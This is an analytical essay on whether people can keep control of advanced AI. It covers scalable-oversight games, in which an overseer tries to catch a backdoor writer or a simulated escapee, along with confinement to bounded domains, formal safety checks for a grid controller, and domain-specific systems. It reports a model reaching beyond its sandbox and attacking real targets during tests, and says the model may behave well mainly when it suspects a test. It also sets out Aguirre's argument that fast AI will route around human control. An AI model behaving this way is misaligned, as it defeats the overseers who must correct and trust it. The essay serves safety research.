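Suppose a grid operator objects to 80 percent of faulty plans and, by mistake, to 5 percent of sound ones. If 20 percent of the agent's plans are faulty, then out of 10,000 plans the operator objects to 1,600 faulty ones and 400 sound ones, so four in five objections are justified. Now suppose the agent improves until only 1 percent of its plans are faulty. The same operator objects to 80 faulty plans and 495 sound ones, so about six in seven objections are mistaken. The operator is as good at the job as before, but both the operator and their manager will start to doubt the operator's judgment when most of the objections turn out to be wrong.

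Delaying a sound repair by an hour does little harm, but approving a bad one could cut off a hospital, so operators have reason to object even when the agent is probably right. The company can make it easier to refuse, for example by treating an objection as a request for a second check rather than a verdict on the agent. It can also stop judging operators by how often their objections turn out to be right.

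Withdrawing a whole system is harder than rejecting one plan. Relins and Birks point out that organisations find it difficult to abandon technology they have already deployed, because they have spent the money, staff have come to depend on the system, and leaders have publicly promised savings. They therefore want police forces to test general-purpose models before using them.

Overseers do sometimes halt risky work, at least for a few weeks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October, after tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests in real time and reassessing how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and testing after its own incident in September. But AISI exists to find dangers,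 and pausing its tests didn't interrupt essential services. A company whose agent runs such services would find it much harder to pause.

### The argument that control inverts

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that superintelligent agents would absorb human power instead of granting it. Tools such as hammers and spreadsheets make their users more powerful, but Aguirre expects AI to do this less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, until its nominal owners no longer direct it.

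Aguirre defines meaningful control by five requirements. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people could not do this with a superintelligence:

- Control is adversarial. It sets people against a system that is faster, more capable and better at strategy, so they would eventually lose whatever constraints they started with.
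- Even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and in too much depth for people to follow, so their control would be either impossible or meaningless.
- Companies and countries are racing each other, and there is money to be made by delegating more. Both pressures work against careful control.

To illustrate the difference in speed, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten weeks, of work. Every decision that needs the executive's signature holds everyone up. In the retelling by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well and do not rebel, but they gradually find ways around the executive so that the company can run at its own speed. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive and thinks such arguments are getting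 harder to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others predicted years ago have started to appear in deployed systems.

The analogy works best as an argument against having people approve individual actions. But speed alone does not rule out control. The grid controller also acts far faster than any person, but its engineers know what it might do and can set limits beforehand. Engineers cannot do this for a general-purpose agent, so Aguirre's argument is strongest for systems that are both fast and general. The executive could also make the company wait for a signature, though this would waste most of the company's speed, and a company with rivals might not accept that. The analogy therefore depends partly on the claim about competition.

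The claim that control is adversarial can also be challenged for assuming that the system's aims conflict with those of the people controlling it. More resources or continued operation might help a system achieve almost any goal, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Whether it does so depends on the system and its constraints. This objection does not affect Aguirre's argument about aligned systems, which assumes there is no conflict.

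Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop it. They note that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. A factory might double the power of its machines and still have brakes strong enough to stop them. A gap that stays the same may also already be unsafe. Neither quantity has agreed units, so the gap cannot be used to predict when oversight will fail. But since control can remain adequate as the gap widens, Aguirre needs to show that the remaining margin will run out, as well as that AI is improving faster than oversight.

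In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre accepts that controlled superintelligence may be possible in principle. He says developers might achieve it with formally verified systems, which have mathematical proofs about their behaviour, if they expanded capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

### Using AI to oversee AI

To keep up with a superintelligence, people could have a trusted AI check a stronger one, then use the stronger system, once checked, to oversee one that is stronger still. Oversight might then improve as the systems it covers become more capable.

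Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this would work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to catch or stop an opponent, the Houdini. They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players also use. If the Guard has rating $E_G$ and the Houdini $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

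$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Each model has one rating for general ability and separate ratings for playing the overseer, called Guard, and its opponent, called Houdini, in each game. A Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning if the two players' game ratings are equal, and about a 9 percent chance if its rating is 400 points lower. Comparing game ratings with general ability shows whether greater general ability helps the overseer or the opponent more. The researchers used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the Guard in general ability.

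| Game | The Guard's job | Who gained more from greater ability | Estimated oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

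These odds are poor, and they get worse against stronger systems. Engels and colleagues contrast them with the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the US requirement that a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage stay below one in 10,000 per year.

Adding more overseers in a chain makes each step safer by narrowing the gap in ability, but it has limited benefit because every step has to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability but only 300 points above it at the game. By the formula, overseeing it in a single step succeeds 15 percent of the time. With an intermediate system halfway, the overseer at each step is only 50 points behind at the game and succeeds 43 percent of the time, so both steps succeed 18 percent of the time. With three steps, each overseer has a slight advantage, but the chance that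 all three succeed falls back to 16 percent.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The hidden malicious code was often obvious to humans, and acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o. A real overseer could restrict what the system can access, but the Guards in most of these games could not. The exact percentages are therefore a weak guide to what would happen at a power company or an AI lab.

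The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling the judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more. Stronger attackers were more likely to write code that worked, but they did not hide it any better. This suggests that developers can improve oversight by choosing tasks that favour the overseer. For example, the grid company could require its agent to submit every switching plan in a form that an ordinary power-flow simulator can test, since a clever argument for a bad plan would not change the simulator's result.

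*The Oversight Game* reports that Lightman and colleagues trained models much better with feedback on each step of a mathematical solution than with feedback on the final answer alone. It also cites earlier work which found that weak models could oversee stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the gap in ability became too large. AI-assisted oversight can probably keep people in control for longer, especially if the gap between each overseer and the system it checks stays small, but nobody has shown that it works at every level of capability.

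### Whether safer behaviour makes oversight easier

Overseers have less to catch if models behave better, and some evidence suggests that they do. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where an agent could use files or login details from outside its permitted area. Claude Mythos 5, the model in AISI's worst case, did this in 39 percent of scenarios. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did it in 3.1 percent, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model is also more capable, so greater capability does not always bring worse behaviour.

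A twelvefold fall within a few months is a serious point in favour of human control. Developers found a fault and released a later model that showed far less of it, which is how oversight is supposed to work. The fall also weakens the simple prediction that each generation of AI will be harder to keep within its limits than the last.

But Mythos 5.2 more often expresses suspicion that it is being tested than other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96 percent of cases in one of AISI's tests, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving well only when it suspects a test.

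A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than usual. Mythos 5 often attacked while reasoning that its targets were part of a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real. Nobody can tell from the 3.1 percent figure alone whether suspicion made the model's behaviour better or worse here. Records of what the model does in ordinary work would be better evidence, but collecting them depends on monitoring, which AISI has found is getting harder.

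## What confining AI to a domain means

People who oversee an AI system have to judge what it does for as long as it runs. Confinement moves most of that judgment earlier, to when engineers decide what the system can affect. This helps only if they can specify where the domain ends and how much damage the system could do within it.

In 2025, Mateusz proposed a definition in *Bounded AI might be viable*, as part of work at the research group Convergence Analysis. A Bounded AI can have large effects only in a chosen domain, and those effects stay within limits that prevent serious damage. It should have little effect on anything else. The system need not be weak. The grid company's controller has a large effect because it keeps the lights on for a whole region, but it can only adjust generators and batteries.

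The idea builds on researcher Adam Shimi's description of the alignment problem as dealing with effects on the world of unknown size that nobody can interrupt. Mateusz asks whether developers could avoid this problem by building systems that people can stop and whose effects have a known limit. Mateusz presents this as an option for a world in which people neither slow AI down much nor learn in time how to align arbitrarily powerful systems, but does not claim that we live in that world.

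The opposite of a Bounded AI is an Unbounded AI, for which nobody can justify an upper limit on capabilities that would rule out a catastrophe. A system can therefore count as unbounded even if it would never hurt anyone. By this standard, a general-purpose model is unbounded until someone can justify such a limit.

Confining AI to a domain also differs from making it corrigible. According to a reply to a reader's comment on the essay, bounded systems should not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility. People could switch off the grid controller whether or not its designers had trained it to accept shutdown.

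### Effects inside and outside the domain

To specify a Bounded AI, engineers have to work out how large its effects could be and whether people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. The system counts as bounded if these four answers are enough to conclude that using it will not cause unacceptable damage.

One of Mateusz's examples is a lab assistant that searches the scientific literature for possible drugs and tests them in test tubes or on organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown tissue that imitate an organ. Its specification might look like this:

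| | How large could the effects be? | Could people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab | A reaction could damage equipment, but no patients are involved | Yes, because a trusted reviewer assesses each experiment before it starts |
| Outside the lab | Very large, if many patients take a drug that turns out to be harmful | Partly, because trials may reveal the harm, but some side effects take years to appear |

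Mateusz wants tighter limits outside the domain than inside it, because people usually have less control outside. This can be difficult in cases like the drug lab, which is easy to seal off but makes drugs that are supposed to leave it. The boundary therefore has to work as a checkpoint, with animal and human trials and a lot of thought about side effects that might appear late or only in some patients. Software and advice also have to leave the domain to be useful. In such cases, confinement still depends on human oversight, although people can check the finished product instead of supervising every step.

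The table's two columns are related because engineers who are unsure how much damage a system could do need more confidence that they can stop it. This assumes that people notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable, which is more plausible for an overheating reaction than for a drug that causes cancer ten years later. Mateusz thinks people could probably still stop most systems slightly more capable than the safe limit. If so, engineers would have some margin for error in setting that limit.

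Engineers also have to understand the domain well enough to fill in the table. Mateusz concludes that this rules out Bounded AI for AI safety research as a whole, because a mistake could be very harmful and people still understand the field poorly. A bounded system might help with parts of that research if people can reliably check its results.

The answers in the table do not have to be numbers, and Mateusz deliberately leaves "unacceptable damage" vague, so two teams could agree on every fact about the lab assistant and still disagree about whether it is bounded. The table is useful mainly because it makes engineers consider what happens outside the domain, which they might otherwise leave to someone else.

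### Whether useful systems can stay below the danger level

Confinement is only attractive if bounded systems can do valuable work. Mateusz uses the term "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" for the range of abilities high enough to be valuable but too low to be catastrophic. The essay's main conjecture is that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that stay in this zone. Each system would be very good at some things and poor at others, so the world would need many of them.

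Whether an AI system can be both useful and safe depends on whether developers can raise one ability without raising the others. Suppose, as a toy example, that only two abilities matter, chemistry and persuasion, each scored from 0 to 10. A system can discover important drugs if it scores at least 7 in chemistry. It becomes dangerous if the product of its scores exceeds 40, because it could then both design a poison and talk someone into making it. A system that scores 8 in chemistry and 3 in persuasion is useful and safe, since 8 × 3 = 24. But if training always raises both abilities together, with persuasion one point behind, a system that reaches 7 in chemistry scores 6 in persuasion. Since 7 × 6 = 42, any system that can discover important drugs is then also dangerous.

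Mateusz gives several reasons to think that abilities can vary independently. OpenAI's o1 model was better at reasoning than the older GPT-4o but worse at some language tasks. It could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. Human abilities are also partly independent. People with dyslexia or dyscalculia have trouble in one area while their general intelligence is unaffected, although researchers have found a general factor in human intelligence, which suggests that abilities rise together.

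The evidence from AI models dates from early 2025, and models have become much more capable since then. Developers also can't rely on odd gaps in a model's abilities for safety, because the gaps are accidental and the next model may not have them. Mateusz recognises this and argues that developers could create gaps on purpose. For example, a model for drug research does not need to learn about politics.

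The conjecture is hardest to defend in what Mateusz calls high-risk domains, where the abilities needed for great benefits are difficult to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. The essay's examples include medical research, self-driving cars, psychotherapy and software on which lives depend, which are some of the areas where people most want help from AI. Mateusz leaves open whether the Goldilocks zone exists, how large it is, and whether it would stay stable as systems change.

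### Five places to draw the line

Software scaffolding that lets an AI model plan and use tools over many steps gives it new abilities, while a monitor that blocks suspicious actions takes some away. Mateusz therefore distinguishes between the model and the joint system, which includes everything around the model. Harm depends on what the joint system can do, so developers can put a boundary in any of at least five places, either inside the model or around it.

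Developers can confine a model by leaving dangerous subjects out of its training. Mateusz would want the drug lab's assistant to understand chemistry but be poor at predicting people's behaviour and lack the computer skills to copy itself to another machine. This boundary is strong because a model cannot misuse an ability it does not have, even if someone removes the safeguards around it.

One unusual proposal is to train a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian, a language that died out thousands of years ago. A weaker AI would translate its answers into English only if they were about medical research. The scientific AI would struggle to manipulate anyone directly, and if it escaped, Sumerian text would appear in strange places on the internet. Mateusz does not necessarily take the proposal seriously, but it shows that developers could limit how a model communicates without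 limiting what it knows about science.

Removing knowledge may also make a model worse at its job. Drexler argues that a system's task can be bounded even if its knowledge of the world is not. A translation system, for instance, translates better if it knows what the text is about. Drexler considers translation a service that could be superintelligent and still safe, which implies that safety does not always require restricting what a system knows.

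Developers can confine an AI by limiting the actions it can take. A grid controller with no email account, for example, cannot send emails even if it knows how to write them. Engineers can check this kind of limit without understanding the model's inner workings, because the limit is in the software and equipment around the model. But the model keeps the underlying ability, so anyone who connects it to an email account immediately removes the protection.

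The limits can vary by task. Mateusz describes a computer assistant that could tidy folders and fix formatting with few restrictions, but would face more checks as its tasks became riskier. An AI surgeon could first test each movement on a digital model of the patient's body, and hand over to a human surgeon when it was very uncertain and a mistake would be disastrous.

Some of the essay's limits on knowledge would work better as limits on action. Mateusz says that an AI software engineer should be unable to introduce security holes deliberately, but a good software engineer has to know what security holes look like to avoid them. It seems more realistic to let the model have this knowledge and test its code thoroughly before anyone uses it.

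Confining an AI can also mean limiting how long it works and what resources it uses. In Drexler's model of AI services, each service produces a bounded result, using bounded resources, in bounded time. The grid company might give a planning service ten minutes and a fixed amount of computing power to write a repair schedule. When the service finishes, it stops and keeps no memory of the job. The same model running for months with its own budget would have far more opportunity to pursue a long plan or acquire resources, even with no additional knowledge.

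Drexler puts these limits on individual services, not on what they can do together. Because some services develop others, the collection could keep improving even if no single system improves itself. Drexler accepts that people could use AI services to do harm or to build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. Time limits on each service would not prevent a long plan if one service could leave instructions for the next.

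One way to confine AI is to keep it from pursuing goals. Karnofsky's tool AI leaves every action to a person. It can know about every subject, so it is limited in the kind of thing it does rather than the field it works in. In 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark revived the idea as a national strategy, in which governments would allow all AI tools that met safety standards.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more detailed design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so that the system does not become overconfident in one theory when several fit the evidence. Developers would train it to explain the world, not to imitate or please people.

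Karnofsky's tool still searches for the action that would best achieve something, whereas Scientist AI only has to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. For example, the grid company could ask Scientist AI how likely a repair plan is to cut power to a hospital. If the company allowed a risk of at most one in a thousand and the answer was three in a hundred, it would reject the plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI this way to check the actions of AI agents. The combined system would then include an agent that pursues goals, even though Scientist AI itself does not.

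Bounded AI is nearly the opposite of tool AI. Mateusz would let systems act as agents but confine each one to a narrow domain, limiting their generality rather than their autonomy.

A company can confine a model by offering it only to approved customers or by forbidding certain uses. A hospital might get access to a model that discusses dangerous viruses in detail, while the public gets one that refuses. These limits mainly protect against misuse. They do much less to prevent loss of control, because a model could still act against people's interests while working for a trustworthy hospital.

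Other proposals address how people could come to trust that a boundary will hold, rather than where to draw it. The company Conjecture wants to build systems that reason as humans do, which should make it easier to predict what they can do. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons a person is. Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches, would require mathematical evidence that a system stays within its limits.

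### Where three real systems draw the line

Real systems often combine several kinds of boundary, and companies do not always describe them clearly. The table below compares AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes; MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for diagnosing patients; and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of a general-purpose model from Anthropic.

| Boundary | AlphaFold 2 | MAI-DxO | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
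|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Protein sequences and structures | No boundary, because it runs on general-purpose models | No boundary, because both use the same general-purpose model |
| Actions | Outputs a predicted structure | Asks questions, requests tests and gives a diagnosis | Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology |
| Time and resources | One prediction at a time | One case at a time, with an optional budget for tests | No boundary specific to either version |
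| Goals | Does not plan or act | Works towards a diagnosis over several steps | Can work as an agent |
| Users | Available to anyone | Still in testing | Fable is generally available, but organisations must apply for Mythos |

AlphaFold 2 is a clear example of an AI confined to one domain. Proteins are long chains of molecules called amino acids, and they fold into complicated shapes that largely determine what they do. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict these shapes, mainly from structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. A user enters a sequence of amino acids, and the program returns a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable the prediction is. It has no way to discuss politics or send an email, even with any safeguards removed.

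Mateusz uses AlphaFold as evidence that a bounded system can already provide important benefits. It saves biologists much laboratory work, and its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. However, protein folding suited this approach unusually well. Experiments can show whether a prediction is correct, and scientists had spent decades collecting known protein structures. Nobody has a similar collection of correct answers for how to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty.

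AlphaFold also does only one part of a larger job. Knowing the shape of a protein helps researchers look for a drug, but they still have to choose a disease, design the drug and test it. If a general-purpose agent did the whole job, using AlphaFold as a tool, AlphaFold would still be narrow, but the combined system would not. Mateusz says only that AlphaFold will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

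### Microsoft's plan for domain-specific superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has made confinement part of his company's public strategy. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that solve particular problems, tend to be specific to one domain and have real restrictions on their autonomy. Suleyman rejects the aim of building a system that beats people at everything. He expects a series of domain-specific superintelligences to provide almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks, because they would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

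Suleyman writes that nobody he has met, including AI developers and safety researchers, has a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Every company and government that had one would have to contain and align it continuously. This is a good reason to want confinement, but it does not show that Microsoft's systems are confined.

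Suleyman's three examples of domains are all areas in which AI could help people, but a bounded domain also has to exclude something, and the examples differ a lot in how much they exclude. Medical diagnosis has fairly clear limits. Clean energy covers new materials, batteries, electricity grids, carbon removal and nuclear fusion, so it is closer to a goal than a domain. The third is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported. It seems such a companion could be asked to do almost anything.

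Suleyman's main example of progress is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain how it works. A single language model plays five doctors:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses.
- One chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
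- One objects to expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
- One checks that the requested tests exist and that the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Doctors helped design the process but did not build the underlying model. Nori and colleagues tested the orchestrator with models from several companies, and it raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

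To test it, the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. MAI-DxO started with a few sentences about the patient and had to request everything else. A second language model held the full case file and revealed only what a doctor could have learned from each question or test. If MAI-DxO requested a test that was not in the file, the second model made up a plausible result, since "not available" would have been a clue that the test was irrelevant. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the second model's responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

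This is a harder test than a multiple-choice exam. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) notes that medical AI typically receives all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead has to choose which information to gather, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

The results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the 304 cases. Generalist doctors got 36 percent right with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent. A cheaper version got 81 percent of the difficult cases right.

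These are impressive results, but the comparison favours the AI. In 2025 Suleyman wrote that doctors reach at most about 20 percent on these cases, but they scored well above that when they were allowed to look things up. The doctors in the study also worked alone and were not specialists, while a hospital would usually give such cases to specialists or a team. MAI-DxO did not treat any real patients. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) states that studies of this kind do not establish whether AI is safe or effective in real care. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO with doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients who agree to take part will also receive standard care.

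The more important question for confinement is where MAI-DxO's ability comes from. It got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are general-purpose models from OpenAI. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch, gives scores for the models with and without the orchestrator:

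| Model | Alone, difficult cases | With MAI-DxO, difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

The orchestrator helped every model in the table, and it helped GPT-5.5 a lot. But GPT-5 alone, with a short, simple prompt, scored about ten points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with the orchestrator. In the emergency department cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent with or without the orchestrator. So most of the medical ability was already in the general-purpose models, which can also write software or plan a holiday.

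MAI-DxO's orchestrator allows it only to ask questions, request tests and name a disease. This boundary may be enough to prevent many kinds of harm, since these actions offer few ways to cause trouble outside medicine, but anyone with access to the underlying model can use it without the orchestrator. The study shows that developers can build a narrow product from a general-purpose model, but not that they could build an equally good diagnostician that lacked general abilities. Suleyman would need the latter to be possible for the model behind a "domain-specific superintelligence" to be safer than a general one.

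Microsoft may soon provide better evidence. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a frontier healthcare model that the company is creating with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Suleyman has said the model should be ready in 2027. If Microsoft trains it mostly on medicine and it matches GPT-5.5 at diagnosis while being poor at hacking and persuasion, that would support the Goldilocks conjecture. If Microsoft instead adds medical records to a general-purpose model, the model could become better at medicine without being any more confined to it.

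### One model with two sets of limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to the public. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

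Someone who asks Fable for help with a dangerous virus may therefore be refused, while an approved laboratory could get an answer from Mythos. The two differ in their safeguards and access rules, not in what the model learned during training. This lets Anthropic sell a powerful general-purpose model widely without giving everyone its most dangerous skills. But the safeguards have to detect every dangerous request, including those that a user disguises or splits into harmless-looking parts. AlphaFold needs no safeguard against requests for hacking advice because it could not provide any.

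The arrangement is also the reverse of Bounded AI. A bounded system may act in one chosen domain and should have no significant effect elsewhere, whereas Fable can help with almost anything except certain tasks in two fields. A list of forbidden uses protects people only from the dangers its writers anticipated. If Anthropic's staff fail to think of a third dangerous field, Fable can work in it by default, but the grid controller still could not.

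This may still be a reasonable compromise for a company that wants to prevent misuse, especially if few customers need the restricted skills. It offers less protection against a model that acts badly without being asked. When Mythos 5 attacked real targets during AISI's tests in July 2026, its users were government safety researchers, so checking who they were could not have prevented the attacks, though limiting the model's internet access could have.

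## Infrastructure as a bounded domain

Confinement should work best where engineers already know what can go wrong and can measure it. A power grid comes close to this, because its physics is well understood and its lines and generators have limits that instruments can monitor. Grid operators also already work in a way that suits confinement. According to *Assured autonomy* (2025), they keep supply equal to demand and power flows within the limits of the equipment, and they plan for the grid to stay stable after any credible fault rather than optimising for the average day.

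Power grids are a harder test of confining AI to a bounded domain than protein folding is, because grids attract attackers, are hard to switch off, and can fail in ways that spread from one part to another.

### One decision by a grid controller

Suppose a power plant shuts down without warning and leaves a region 80 megawatts (MW) short of electricity. In the first seconds, other power stations automatically increase their output, as they would on a grid without AI. The confined controller has to replace this emergency help before it runs out. The numbers here are invented, but the controller could work like this:

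1. Sensors report the flow on each line, the output of each battery and generator, and the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply.
2. The controller consults a fixed menu of actions. It can raise or lower the output of a dozen named batteries and generators, and nothing else.
3. It proposes an action, which is to have one battery supply 80 MW.
4. A separate, much simpler program checks the proposal against limits that engineers set beforehand. The battery may not increase its output by more than 20 MW a minute, and the line that connects it to the region has room for only 50 MW more.
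5. The battery carries out as much of the proposal as the limits allow.
6. If the sensors fail or the controller stops responding, a conventional controller with fixed rules takes over and alerts the operators.

The check therefore allows 20 MW in the first minute and never more than 50 MW:

| Minute | Controller requests | Ramp limit allows | Line allows | Battery supplies | Shortfall left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
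| 1 | 80 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW | 20 MW | 60 MW |
| 2 | 80 MW | 40 MW | 50 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| 3 | 80 MW | 60 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW | 30 MW |
| 4 | 80 MW | 70 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW | 30 MW |

The check protects the line but leaves the region 30 MW short. The controller has to get that power from somewhere else, perhaps a battery on another line, or operators may have to disconnect some customers. Refusing an action on a grid can therefore cause harm, whereas a drug lab can usually refuse a doubtful experiment at little risk.

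A 2026 survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, lists two established methods for limiting a controller from outside. A control barrier function checks commands where they reach the equipment and lets through only actions that keep the system inside a safe region. Black-Box Simplex switches to a verified safety controller when necessary, without needing access to the AI model.

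If the AI fails while the battery is supplying 50 MW, the conventional controller has to start from 50 MW and change the output gradually, because cutting it straight to zero would create a new shortage. If people take over instead, they have to meet the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for a handover.

### What a proof would cover

Engineers could test the check on thousands of simulated faults, but they might still miss the one that matters. Guaranteed Safe AI aims for mathematical proof instead. It has three parts:

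- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. For a grid, it includes equations for how power flows through the lines and how the frequency responds.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that no line ever carries more than its limit.
- The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Other people can then audit the proof.

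The battery's limits are simple enough to prove by hand. Let $p_t$ be the battery's output after $t$ minutes, starting from zero, and let $r_t$ be the output that the controller requests next. The check sets

$$p_{t+1} = \min(r_t,\ p_t + 20,\ 50)$$

Because the output is the smallest of the three numbers, it never exceeds 50 MW and never rises by more than 20 MW in a minute, whatever the controller requests.

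This proof does not use any facts about the AI, so the two limits would hold even if the controller were brilliant, broken or trying to cause a blackout. That is a big advantage over human oversight, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable than its overseers.

The rule is still dangerous because it only limits increases. The controller could cut the battery's output from 50 MW to zero in one step. It could even switch the battery from supplying 50 MW to charging at 80 MW, and the region would suddenly lose 130 MW. The proof is correct, but nobody included a limit on sudden decreases in the specification.

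Engineers could add a limit on decreases and still overlook how much energy the battery holds. If it holds 25 megawatt-hours, it will run flat after about half an hour at 50 MW, and its output will then drop to zero even if the limit forbids so fast a decrease. Each omission is easy to fix once someone notices it. Infrastructure has an advantage here because engineers have spent more than a century learning how grids fail, but a new kind of controller may cause failures that the old ones never did.

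The world model can also be wrong. Suppose the line already carries 190 MW and the company's records list its limit as 240 MW, so the check finds 50 MW of headroom. If the true limit is 200 MW, the headroom is only 10 MW and the battery overloads the line in the first minute. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, cites a safety check for grid agents whose rate of unsafe approvals rose to 30 percent when line ratings were 20 percent too high. Xia argues that a check is not independent if it relies on the same data as the controller, because both can be wrong in the same way. The grid company should therefore give the check some measurements that the controller does not use.

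It is much harder to prove that a whole grid will stay stable when a neural network controls it. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, says that finding a direct proof may not be tractable. It suggests having AI search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check.

One example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number keeps falling until the grid is back to normal, the grid will settle after a disturbance. A small, trusted program can check the certificate, so engineers do not have to trust the AI that found it, though they still have to trust the world model.

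A guarantee can be useful without ruling out every failure. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields. He thinks formal proofs are already feasible for quite short programs and simple properties, which would include the battery rule. Ammann's programme would also allow specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This suits a grid, where doing nothing may cause a blackout.

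### Google's data-centre cooling

Google put a confined AI in charge of physical equipment several years before the current debate. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and its AI company DeepMind first built a system in 2016 that recommended how to run the cooling in Google's data centres. Human operators reviewed and carried out the recommendations. They learned some better practices from the system, but using it took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether it could work without them.

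By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. This is a small example of the shift from tool to agent that Branwen predicted. The system gained autonomy without becoming more general, because it could still only adjust cooling equipment.

Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the AI chose the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits. It then sent instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against a separate set of limits before carrying them out.

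Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Besides the two-layer check, the system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, stayed in constant communication with the equipment and monitored itself for breaches of the limits. After a breach, it automatically moved to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could overrule the AI or leave AI control at any time.

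The AI improved energy efficiency by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later, compared with the period before AI control. These figures measure energy used per unit of cooling, not the whole data centre's electricity bill. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, but they worked on the project and their article does not test other explanations.

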